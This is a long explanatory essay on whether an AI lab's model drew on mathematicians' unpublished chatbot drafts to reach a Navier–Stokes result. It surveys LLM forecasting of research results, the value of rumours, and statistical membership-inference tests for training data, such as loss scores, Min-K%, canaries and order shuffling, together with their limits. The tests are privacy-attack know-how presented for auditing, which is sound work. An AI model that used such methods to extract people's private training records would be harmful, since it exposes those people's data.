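On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4%, while panels of five experts, deciding by majority vote, scored 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs based on ideas that had never appeared on the internet, the strictest control in the study. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this test alone is weak evidence that the system beats chance. But the score is close to the 64.4% on published ideas in the same field, which suggests that contamination wasn't inflating the published results much.

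*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1% accuracy on a similar task with a model of only 8 billion parameters. GPT-5, without special training for the task, scored 61.1%. No idea appeared in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets covered the same years, so the original model might have learned some of the results before this training began. Mule and colleagues also tested the trained model on papers from 2024 onwards in other fields and on data from Wen and colleagues, and report that the skill carried over. The 2024 limit is a weak safeguard, because a recent model may have trained on papers from that year.

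Vivalt used much stricter controls. The models had no web access and forecast the size of each effect in economics experiments from the researchers' public plans. GPT-6 Astra's test covered 862 effects from 21 papers released after its knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

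Papers aren't the only way results become public, so Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports. Vivalt separately checked whether suspiciously exact forecasts had an innocent explanation, such as a pilot result in the plan. Finally, Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of them, and the models still beat the benchmark on the rest. If a few leaked results had caused the advantage, removing the best forecasts should have eliminated it. These checks don't rule out the possibility that researchers revised a plan after seeing early results.

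This last check works because there are many papers. In a dispute about one theorem, removing the suspicious result leaves nothing to examine.

Other forecasts are about how people respond to surveys. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects, although it overestimated their size. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of this work, but notes that it was low for field experiments, which study people in their everyday surroundings.

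By contrast, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, all from published economics papers. The two studies measure success differently, so their scores don't directly conflict. But a model could have learned the published findings in training, which makes the 78% weaker evidence that models can forecast new results.

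Researchers can check whether models have memorised a study's results by comparing models with training cutoffs before and after the study came out, as *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* does. If memorisation helps, the models with later cutoffs should be more accurate. But newer models are usually better in other ways too, so an improvement is hard to interpret. Finding no improvement is more informative, because it suggests the newer models aren't relying on memorised results.

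All of these studies start from a question that somebody else has chosen. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, come closer to asking what is about to be discovered. In 624 runs across 52 topics, they gave models the papers in a field up to a cutoff date, asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next, and compared these with later papers. The small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, which are more likely to match some later paper and less useful to anyone choosing what to work on. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much this raised the Qwen2.5 models' scores.

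This work shows that a model may not need private information to guess a direction or an outcome correctly, but none of it shows that a model can predict which conjecture will be settled next month. For example, a model trained on the 2023 paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might well suggest making the force smooth, since that was the obvious gap. A leak would be much more plausible if the model produced an unpublished lemma in the same unusual form its author used.

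### What it is worth to know that a problem can be solved

When OpenAI began its effort, six of the seven Millennium problems were open. If a lab divided its computing power evenly among six such problems and then learned which one was within reach, it could put six times as much into that problem. If it had also been splitting its work on each problem equally between proof and disproof, learning which to pursue would double the useful effort, making it 12 times what it was. Those two facts amount to fewer than four yes-or-no answers, since $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$.

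The chance of success rises by less than that. Let $q$ be the chance of success with the original useful effort, one twelfth of the total. If additional effort works like further independent attempts, then $k$ times the effort succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 5%, knowing the problem raises the chance to about 26%, and also knowing the direction raises it to 46%. If $q$ is 50%, knowing the problem alone raises the chance to 98%, so knowing the direction adds almost nothing. The information is most useful when a problem is hard for the lab but still feasible.

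Real attempts aren't independent. Agents may repeat one another's mistakes, which makes extra effort less useful, or build on one another's lemmas, which can make it more useful. Knowing the direction helps by a factor of two at most. A lab that already suspected the conjecture was false would gain less, because it would have put most of its effort into disproving it anyway. For Navier–Stokes, the two directions aren't mutually exclusive.

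A lab can also find out for itself which problem is going well. OpenAI used about 130 billion of its 300 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 2.6 times the 50 billion that an even split over six problems would have given it. The true multiple is somewhat higher, because the total also includes work on easier problems and a few outside the Millennium list. OpenAI says it shifted effort to Navier–Stokes because its agents had succeeded with Euler. A rumour that identified the right problem at the start would have saved the time and money spent finding it.

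The calculation leaves out a lab's decision to start working on a problem at all. If the lab would not have worked on the problem without the news, the value of the news can't be expressed as a multiplier. News can also be false, and a lab that moved all its agents onto the wrong problem would have no chance of solving the right one.

### Searching user data and hearing rumours

An employee with access to stored conversations could search for "Euler" and "smooth forcing" and read any drafts that came up, without having to extract anything from the model. The search might also return the author's name and the date, which the model's output is unlikely to include. Even without reading a draft, an employee who saw that a specialist in fluid equations had begun running very long sessions might guess that a result was close.

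OpenAI denies searching user data for the Navier–Stokes work. Searching the data is a separate allegation from training on it, and should be easier to check because a search would appear in the access logs that OpenAI says it keeps. A search also implies intent, because somebody has to type the query, whereas a draft can influence a model through training without anyone at the company choosing that outcome.

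Rumour is the only source of advance information that OpenAI acknowledges. The rumour of September 1 was that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge had resolved none, but the rumour correctly indicated that something important had happened in work related to one of them.

OpenAI doesn't name the two problems in its account. It tried all the open ones, which suggests that it didn't know which to favour at first. But it writes that by September 6, when it contacted the pair about a joint announcement, the rumour had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes. If staff already believed this when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes, the rumour may have helped them choose the problem as well as prompting them to start. If they made the connection only afterwards, the Euler proof is enough to explain the choice. An investigator could settle this from dated internal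 messages, but not from the model's parameters.

Unpublished results spread easily among people who don't intend to leak them. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes how two teams with simultaneous proofs found each other. Doctoral student Yao-Ting Lin received a draft from one team and heard about the other team's proof in a meeting on the same afternoon. Lin connected the teams, and they discussed combining their papers. The same information could have started a race if it had reached a competitor.

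In response to the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that just the news that a mathematician is pursuing a question can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it", leaving the people who started the project no time to develop it fully. Willison reproduced the warning on September 9. Tao had already argued that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, reversing centuries of open science.

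Ten days later, a mathematician posting on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) was angrier, writing that most of the mathematical community had rightly scorned an AI company for acting "on the smell of a rumour" before any announcement.

Mathematicians raced one another on rumours before there were language models, but a rival group could rarely find a proof within days of hearing one. The people with the original idea usually had time to develop it. Thousands of AI agents can work fast enough to take away that time. Talks and early drafts also leave dated public evidence of who had which idea. If mathematicians became more secretive and stopped giving talks about unfinished work, disputes like Thom's and Buckmaster's would become harder to resolve.

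### Telling a model that a proof exists

News that a problem is solvable might also change how hard a model tries. Language models often respond to a famous open problem by noting that it is unsolved. OpenAI tried to prevent this when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the cycle double cover conjecture.

According to the conjecture, every network of points and lines without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. A bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the network in two. The outlines of a cube's six faces are one such collection, because each of the cube's 12 edges belongs to two faces.

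OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* instructs the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It forbids the model from replying that the conjecture is open or searching the web for a solution. The model must spend at least eight hours on the problem before it considers giving up, and it may return only a complete proof.

Much of the prompt is about how to organise the work. The model can run up to 64 agents at once and should start them on very different approaches. It should not tell most of them which approach is currently the favourite, so that they don't all follow the same attractive dead end. Other agents look for flaws in every proposed proof. If an approach depends on an unproved lemma as hard as the conjecture, the model has to mark that approach as blocked until somebody proposes a new idea.

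The model found a proof in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the necessary effort.

Telling the model that a proof existed may have helped it succeed, but OpenAI's prompt also supplied many agents, separate lines of attack and constant checking, and any of these could have made the difference. The model found the proof too quickly to have needed the eight hours, though the instruction may still have discouraged it from giving up after ten minutes. To isolate the effect of saying that a proof exists, OpenAI would have to run the same prompt many times with and without that sentence. The test should include false conjectures, because a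 model that has been told a proof exists may be more likely to make one up.

Anthropic's work on the unit-distance conjecture has a similar limitation. Its employees already knew that OpenAI's model had disproved the conjecture when they tried their own model. To measure how much that knowledge helped, they would need attempts made before the announcement by people who didn't know the answer.

A developer can also tell a model that a proof exists without any reason to believe one does. If encouragement makes a model try harder, it can do so even when the developer has no inside information.

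A reliable rumour can tell a developer where persistence will succeed, which a prompt can't. That knowledge is worth little for problems that are cheap to try and a great deal for the most expensive ones. At $2,000 a problem, a lab could tell its model that 100 conjectures are all solvable and spend only $200,000 finding out which ones are. At several million dollars a problem, roughly what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, the same approach would cost hundreds of millions.

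## Statistical tests of whether a text was trained on

Thom and Buckmaster had to ask OpenAI whether it had trained on their sessions, because they couldn't look at its training data. In principle, someone in their position could test the model instead. Training on a text should raise the probability that the model gives it, and membership inference is the attempt to detect this increase. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the basic form, in which the tester can query a model but can't look inside it, and must decide whether a given record was in its training data. One of the paper's data sets contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone could reveal something private.

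### Three ways to score a text

The simplest score is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens it is

$$L_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The basic test in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) flags any text whose loss falls below a chosen threshold.

In the example sentence "Count the colourings modulo three", each word counts as one token. Two hypothetical models give each word these probabilities, based on the words before it.

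| Word | Model under test | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| colourings | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| modulo | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| three | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For the model under test, the five probabilities multiply to 0.001, so the loss is $-\ln(0.001)/5 \approx 1.38$. By itself, that number is weak evidence of whether the text was in the training data, because a stock phrase like "thank you very much" has a low loss in almost any model, and an unusual sentence may have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

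A reference model corrects for this. It should resemble the model under test but have no exposure to the text, and the tester subtracts its loss:

$$L_\theta(x) - L_{\mathrm{ref}}(x).$$

The reference model's probabilities multiply to 0.0001, which gives a loss of 1.84 and a difference of about −0.46. A negative difference suggests that the text was trained on. Here the difference comes entirely from the words "modulo three", which express the idea.

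Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no reference model. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their Min-K% score therefore ignores the easy words and averages over $M_k(x)$, the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

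$$\frac{1}{|M_k(x)|}\sum_{x_i \in M_k(x)}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

They set $k$ to 20, but 40 is easier to follow for a five-word sentence because it selects two words. For the model under test, these are "Count" and "colourings", and the score is $(\ln 0.10 + \ln 0.20)/2 \approx -1.96$. In the reference model, the two lowest probabilities are both 0.10, so the score is −2.30. A higher score suggests that the model was trained on the text. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the method tends to wrongly flag text outside the training data if that text consists of common words.

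### What a hit and a miss are worth

Each method gives a text a score, and the tester chooses the threshold for flagging it as training data. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of texts from the training data that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. A looser threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarize a test's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random text from the training data gets a more suspicious score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those that wrongly flag half of all texts outside the training data, so two tests with an AUC of 0.55 can be very different. One might identify a tenth of the training texts with certainty and do no better than chance on the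 rest, which could support an accusation that those texts were trained on. The other might shift every score slightly and never identify any text with enough confidence to support one.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance that a draft was in the training data, and uses a test with a detection rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the test flags the draft, the probability becomes

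$$\frac{0.10\times 0.05}{0.10\times 0.05+0.90\times 0.01}\approx 0.36.$$

If it doesn't, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90\times 0.99}\approx 0.096.$$

A hit makes a leak much more plausible but still less likely than not. A miss barely changes the likelihood of a leak, because the test fails to detect 95% of the texts that were in the training data. A developer who got no hit would therefore have little basis for announcing that the draft had not been in the training data.

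### Old texts, new texts and results near chance

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on open models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. No test reached an AUC above 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub. On research papers, the largest model's AUC was 0.527 using the loss, 0.530 using Min-K% and 0.555 using a reference model.

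They give two reasons. First, developers train large models on enormous data sets and usually go through them only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Second, documents share a lot of text. Over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the research papers held out of training also appeared in the training data.

Shi and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher average AUC, 0.72, for Min-K% on a benchmark called WikiMIA. It uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles about events after January 1, 2023 as the texts the model wasn't trained on. The model can't have trained on the newer articles, but they also mention different people and events. When Duan and colleagues replaced their own held-out Wikipedia articles with newer ones, the AUC of the reference test on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model was the same, so the test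 was detecting the age of the text.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) separated the two groups without using a model's output. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *CheckMIABench*. Anyone who tests a 2026 draft against texts written later faces the same problem.

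Wang and colleagues removed the age difference by using models whose developers had shuffled the training data and saved checkpoints along the way. They compared text a checkpoint had already been trained on with text that came later in the training data, and the shuffling made the two groups otherwise alike. On models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published tests did significantly better than chance. WikiMIA is still used, including in *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another score of the same family.

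### Stronger tests and a controlled experiment

The earlier tests might have failed because they were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known tests in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. This test requires many reference models, and they trained over 4,000, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. For each model under test, they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data, so that any text was in the training data of about half of them. They then checked whether the tested model's loss on a text was more like the losses of the models trained with that text or those trained without it.

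The test beat chance, but under normal training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. In one experiment with a smaller model, 713 of the 1,000 texts it flagged most strongly had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. For many texts, retraining the same model with its data in a different random order reversed the test's verdict.

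*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The researchers used OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data, checkpoints and training order. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training with some passages replaced. To choose the replacements, they collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair at random. The institute's original model was a near-perfect reference because its training differed only at the replaced passages.

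The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model had no earlier exposure to either document and trained on the inserted one once. Insertion made each token of a document about 2% more probable on average, and in 85.4% of the pairs the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. The effect is therefore real, but it varies so much between documents that it rarely identifies an individual inserted document. The test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score that allows for noise in each document raised this to 8.8%.

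Detection depended heavily on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic score detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of research papers, close to the rate in the worked example above. Scoring more than the first 4,096 tokens of a long paper hardly helped.

These results used a reference model that no outsider could have. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. The AUC fell to 0.603 when the reference was a public checkpoint from before the experiment, and to 0.519 when the test used loss alone, with no reference model.

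Repetition improved detection the most. On research papers, Banaei and colleagues detected about 6% after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated copies are rough, because each rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the trace, but 89% of the average effect remained after the full post-training recipe, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

Research papers that were in neither model's training data also became about 4% more probable per token, a bigger increase than a paper gained from being inserted itself. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from research papers, so the model had become better at predicting papers in general. A tester who compared two models without matched control papers could therefore mistake training on similar work for training on a particular mathematical draft. In a dispute like Buckmaster's, the model would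 very likely have trained on similar work, because the earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public.

Pooling documents works far better than testing one. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the group had been in the training data, at a false positive rate of 5%. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also concluded that such tests work on large models only when the tester presents many documents. But pooling doesn't correct for badly chosen controls. When Banaei and colleagues used StackExchange posts as controls for 13 research papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly flagged the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

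### The paywalled O'Reilly books

Outsiders have tried such a test on OpenAI's commercial models. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) asked whether the models had trained on books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that keeps most of each book behind a paywall and had no licensing agreement with OpenAI.

The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice quiz in which it had to pick the original paragraph from a set that also included three paraphrases by another AI model. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, to cancel out any preference for answer A. They then averaged the results for each book and compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it.

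The AUC on paywalled text was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.54 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff as GPT-4o. GPT-4o Mini is a useful check because a difference in style between older and newer books should have affected its score too. However, its score may also be lower because smaller models memorise less.

The comparison for GPT-4o included only 24 books, five of them from after the cutoff, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Rosenblat and colleagues later found that draft chapters of two of those five had been on the publisher's platform before the cutoff. Training on those drafts would have lowered GPT-4o's AUC, so the mistake probably makes the result look weaker than it should. It also shows how hard it is to find texts that a model definitely hasn't trained on, even for a team that includes the publisher's chief executive,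 Tim O'Reilly. His position gives him an interest in the outcome, which the paper discloses.

GPT-4o also picked the original 78% of the time in the newer books, where guessing would give 25%. Capable models can tell human prose from a paraphrase without having trained on either, so their scores on older and newer books can differ less. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the quiz may no longer work on them.

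Even if GPT-4o trained on paywalled text, the quiz can't show how that text got into the training data. One possible source is LibGen, a pirate library that contained all the books. Rosenblat and colleagues add that excerpts may have come from quotations on other websites or from users pasting them into their queries. Pasting by users would be a fairly innocent explanation for the publisher, but it is what Thom and Buckmaster were asking about.

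### Why the false positive rate is so hard to know

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to using these tests as proof at all. To accuse a developer, you have to show that the test would rarely flag your text if the developer had not trained on it. The false positive rate that matters is therefore

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr\big[\text{the test flags } x \,\big|\, \text{the model was trained without } x\big].$$

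The false positive probability is over the randomness in training, with the text $x$ held fixed. To measure it, you would have to train the model many times without $x$ and count how often the test still flags $x$. An outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do this.

Testers usually count false alarms on other texts instead, which can give a badly wrong false positive rate for the text in question. A draft might, by luck, be suspiciously easy to predict for half of all models that never trained on it. If every control text always gets an innocent score, the controls suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the rate for this draft is 50%. A tester with only one model to examine would not notice the error. This example is extreme, but verdicts flipped between training runs in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, which shows that this kind of luck matters in practice.

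Good controls are also hard to find. Texts written after the training cutoff differ in content from earlier ones, as in WikiMIA. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but using them limits the test to those few weeks, and the developer's stated cutoff may be inexact.

An author could also test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the version of a draft that the developer may have had than to earlier versions that never left the author's computer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a problem with this kind of comparison. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter text, because publication filled the web, and so the rest of the training data, with reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia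 entries about Harry Potter. This matters less for a draft that nobody else has read, but a recorded talk about it could have the same effect. Final versions also tend to be more polished than early ones, which by itself could make them more probable.

A mathematician may need only evidence that shifts the odds, not proof, but the size of the shift still depends on the unknown false positive rate. If the detection rate is 5% and the false positive rate is 1%, a hit multiplies the odds that the text was trained on by five. If the false positive rate is actually 5%, a hit leaves the odds unchanged, and if it is 10%, a hit halves them. Not knowing the false positive rate is less of a problem when the detection rate is high. At a detection rate of 79%, the figure for eight copies, a hit would multiply the odds by almost eight even if the false positive rate were 10%.

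### Random strings planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept a test whose false positive rate follows from the author's own random choice. The author plants a canary, a random string that has no reason to appear anywhere else. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of strings that the author might have picked. The tester ranks them all by the loss the model gives them, lowest first, and flags the text if the real canary is among the first $k$. Then

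$$\mathrm{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the canary never influenced the model, the real string is one random pick among many, so it is equally likely to land in any position. This holds regardless of the training data or chance variation in the training run.

Suppose a mathematician draws a random nine-digit number and puts it in a footnote. There are a billion possibilities, so the tester compares the real number with 999 others drawn the same way. If it ranks in the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The mathematician should record the draw beforehand, for instance in a dated file with a third party. Otherwise a sceptic could suspect that they tried many numbers on the model, then claimed to have used the one that scored best.

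A random string may not survive as a canary in a draft typed into a chatbot. It looks like an account number or a password, which OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks, so the filter could remove the canary and leave the theorem. A canary made of ordinary wording would avoid this. The author could choose ten places where two phrasings are equally good and toss a coin for each, which makes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible versions. If the test counts as positive only when the model gives the shared version the lowest loss of all, its false positive rate is below 0.1%. A program that summarised the conversation would still destroy the pattern.

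A canary test rarely gives false alarms, but it can miss text that was trained on. If the model saw the real string only once, that string may well rank in the middle of the other candidates. Nobody can add a canary to a past conversation, so the method couldn't help Thom in August.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as a test. A watermark spreads a random preference for certain words through a whole text. They cite work that detects a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but one person's drafts would make up a far smaller share.

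The remaining option is to see whether the model recites the text, which anyone can try on a public chatbot because it needs no access to probabilities. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, and the passage wasn't in the prompt, coincidence is very unlikely. Failure to get a recitation proves little, though. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of the 713 texts their test had correctly flagged would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract reliably.

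### Testing the order of a list

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use a random choice that is already present in most benchmarks, the order of the questions. The questions usually have no natural order, so a model that was not trained on the published file should assign its order no higher probability than any other. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability than shuffled ones, it must have trained on the file.

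The tester shuffles the list $m$ times and counts how many shuffles the model finds more probable than the original. Write $X$ for the list in its published order and $X_{\pi_i}$ for the $i$-th shuffle. The p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had no exposure to the file, is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\,i:\log p_\theta(X)<\log p_\theta(X_{\pi_i})\,\}}{m+1}.$$

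If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original, $\hat p = 1/100$; if four are, it is 5/100. With $m$ shuffles, $\hat p$ can't be smaller than $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would need a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the list into sections, compare each section's original order with the average of its shuffles, and combine the differences in a standard statistical test.

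They tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after planting benchmarks in its training data. For three benchmarks planted once, the sectioned test gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so it detected none of them. It became reliable at about four copies, and at ten copies the largest p-value was about two in a hundred billion.

Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination in existing open models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied their test to several models and multilingual benchmarks, using a strict significance level of 0.001, and found contamination in every model but one. Both groups looked for copies of complete files. Oren and colleagues warn that their test can't rule out other forms of contamination, such as training on the source material behind a benchmark.

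A proof is a poor candidate for this test because its steps have to come in a certain order. But a draft may include a list of examples or numerical checks whose order is arbitrary. An author who shuffled such a list before sharing it would have a kind of canary that wouldn't look like a password.

### What the tests could do for a research draft

Outsiders usually can't run these tests, because most require the probabilities that the model gives to a text the tester chooses. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) describes having access only to the model's replies as the most stringent situation. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders couldn't get even replies, because OpenAI used an internal model. The public GPT-6 Astra is a different checkpoint, so testing it wouldn't settle what the internal model had trained on. OpenAI could run the tests itself, but it can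 also search its training data directly, which is a better way to find an exact copy.

Suppose OpenAI did run such a test, with a reference model as good as the one Banaei and colleagues had. If a draft appeared in the training data once, the worked example would apply almost unchanged. The test would probably miss the draft, and the miss would be uninformative. The test would be more informative if the same text had been pasted repeatedly. If one lemma went into eight sessions word for word and the detection rate were 79%, a hit would raise a 10% probability that the lemma was in the training data to about 90%, and a miss would lower it to about 2%. But the training data might contain fewer identical copies, because people revise drafts between sessions and the developer may have kept only some of the sessions.

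Months of work could also produce enough separate notes for a pooled test. The controls would have to be notes that the same person wrote on the same subject in the same period but never typed into the chatbot. Someone who pasted in everything, as Buckmaster says he and Alpöge did with their drafts, would have no controls.

Small changes in format also matter. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX source, the markup mathematicians write in, and found that the effect was only about a third as large when they tested text from the same paper's PDF instead of the source. A tester should therefore use the exact text that was entered into the chat window, not the finished paper.

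Changes of wording are a worse problem for these tests. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data, replaced 5% of the tokens with others similar in meaning, and set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of texts the model had not trained on. It flagged only 2–8% of the altered texts, so a lightly edited copy of a training text was less likely to be flagged than an unrelated text. Shi and colleagues had found that Min-K% worked almost as well on paraphrases as on originals, but they measured this on WikiMIA, where a paraphrase of an old article is still about old events.

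### Why a test on strings misses an idea

Rewording is a symptom of a deeper problem. All of these scores measure how probable one particular string is, and an idea can appear in any number of strings. Let $q$ be the statement of a problem and $A$ the set of all answers that use a certain route. The probability that the model takes the route is

$$P(\text{route}\mid q)=\sum_{y\in A}p_\theta(y\mid q).$$

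Training on summaries or synthetic exercises could greatly raise this sum while hardly changing the probability of the draft's own sentences. Suppose it increases how often a model tries counting modulo 3 from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one tries it rises from about 10% to about 63%.

A 20-token remark would barely change the average loss of an 8,000-token draft. Even if each token in the remark became 2.7 times as probable, the draft's average loss would change by only about a ninth as much as Banaei and colleagues measured for an exact copy. Scoring the remark alone avoids this dilution but leaves very little text to measure. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the AUC was 0.587, even with their near-perfect reference.

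The opposite error is also possible, because a model that can recite a draft may still be unable to use its method. A canary that ranked first would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the draft, but the model might still have produced the disputed proof without using the draft.

Duan and colleagues suggest redefining membership to include any text whose meaning is close enough to something in the training data. For a research idea, a tester could come closer to this by giving the model only the problem many times and counting how often it proposes the draft's approach. The tester would have to compare that count with the count from a model trained without the draft. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation if a public paper had suggested the same approach in the meantime.

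## What the proof, its route and its timing can show

Outsiders can read the proofs that OpenAI's internal model produces. Buckmaster and Thom both grew suspicious because a proof took a route that they had been working on and that few other people had chosen. That coincidence means less if the model would often have taken the same route without their drafts, but outsiders can't count how often it proposes a particular approach.

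### How much a shared route is worth

Suppose a model trained on a draft would take the draft's route 90% of the time, and the same model without the draft would take it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4.5. For someone who thought a leak 5% likely beforehand, the odds of a leak become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.90}{0.20}\approx 0.24,$$

which is a probability of about 19%.

The 20% is for a single attempt. If a lab runs 20 separate groups of agents and each has a 20% chance of trying the route without the draft, the chance that at least one tries it is $1-0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. With the draft, the chance is close to 100%, so the ratio falls to about 1.01 and the 5% stays at 5%.

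Readers see only the route of the attempt that succeeded, and this depends on which routes can work as well as on which ones the model tries. Imagine a model that spends 60% of its attempts on the approach experts favour and 10% on a neglected one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on the favoured approach and one in 20 on the neglected one, and nothing else works, the share of proofs that use the neglected approach is

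$$\frac{0.10\times 0.05}{0.10\times 0.05+0.60\times 0.001}\approx 0.89.$$

If the popular routes fail, any successful proof must take an unpopular one, so an unpopular route is weak evidence of a leak. The success itself may still be surprising, and that can favour a leak. But multiplying a likelihood ratio for the success by one for the route counts the same surprise twice unless the second ratio is calculated only among successful attempts.

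### The forced route and the Kun–Thom approach

The word "forced", which Buckmaster called a "red flag", is weak evidence because the agents working on versions C and D would have looked for a forced blowup anyway. The idea that such a blowup exists was not secret either. Tao's post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, on his blog What's new, describes it as widely expected, though the post appeared after the pair's announcement and may partly reflect hindsight.

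Starting with the Euler equations is even less suspicious, because the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano called this "the natural path to Navier-Stokes" before the dispute, in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

The method could have reached OpenAI by word of mouth, in which case the proofs would look as similar as if it had come through training. In a post from the time, collected in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work. He called it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's sessions. He gave no source for either claim. OpenAI's own account mentions only a rumour that two problems had been resolved.

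The rumour may even have misled OpenAI's staff. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". For Navier–Stokes, the natural reading is that fluids always stay smooth, as versions A and B state. If OpenAI's staff heard the rumour in that form, it would have drawn them away from the forced route.

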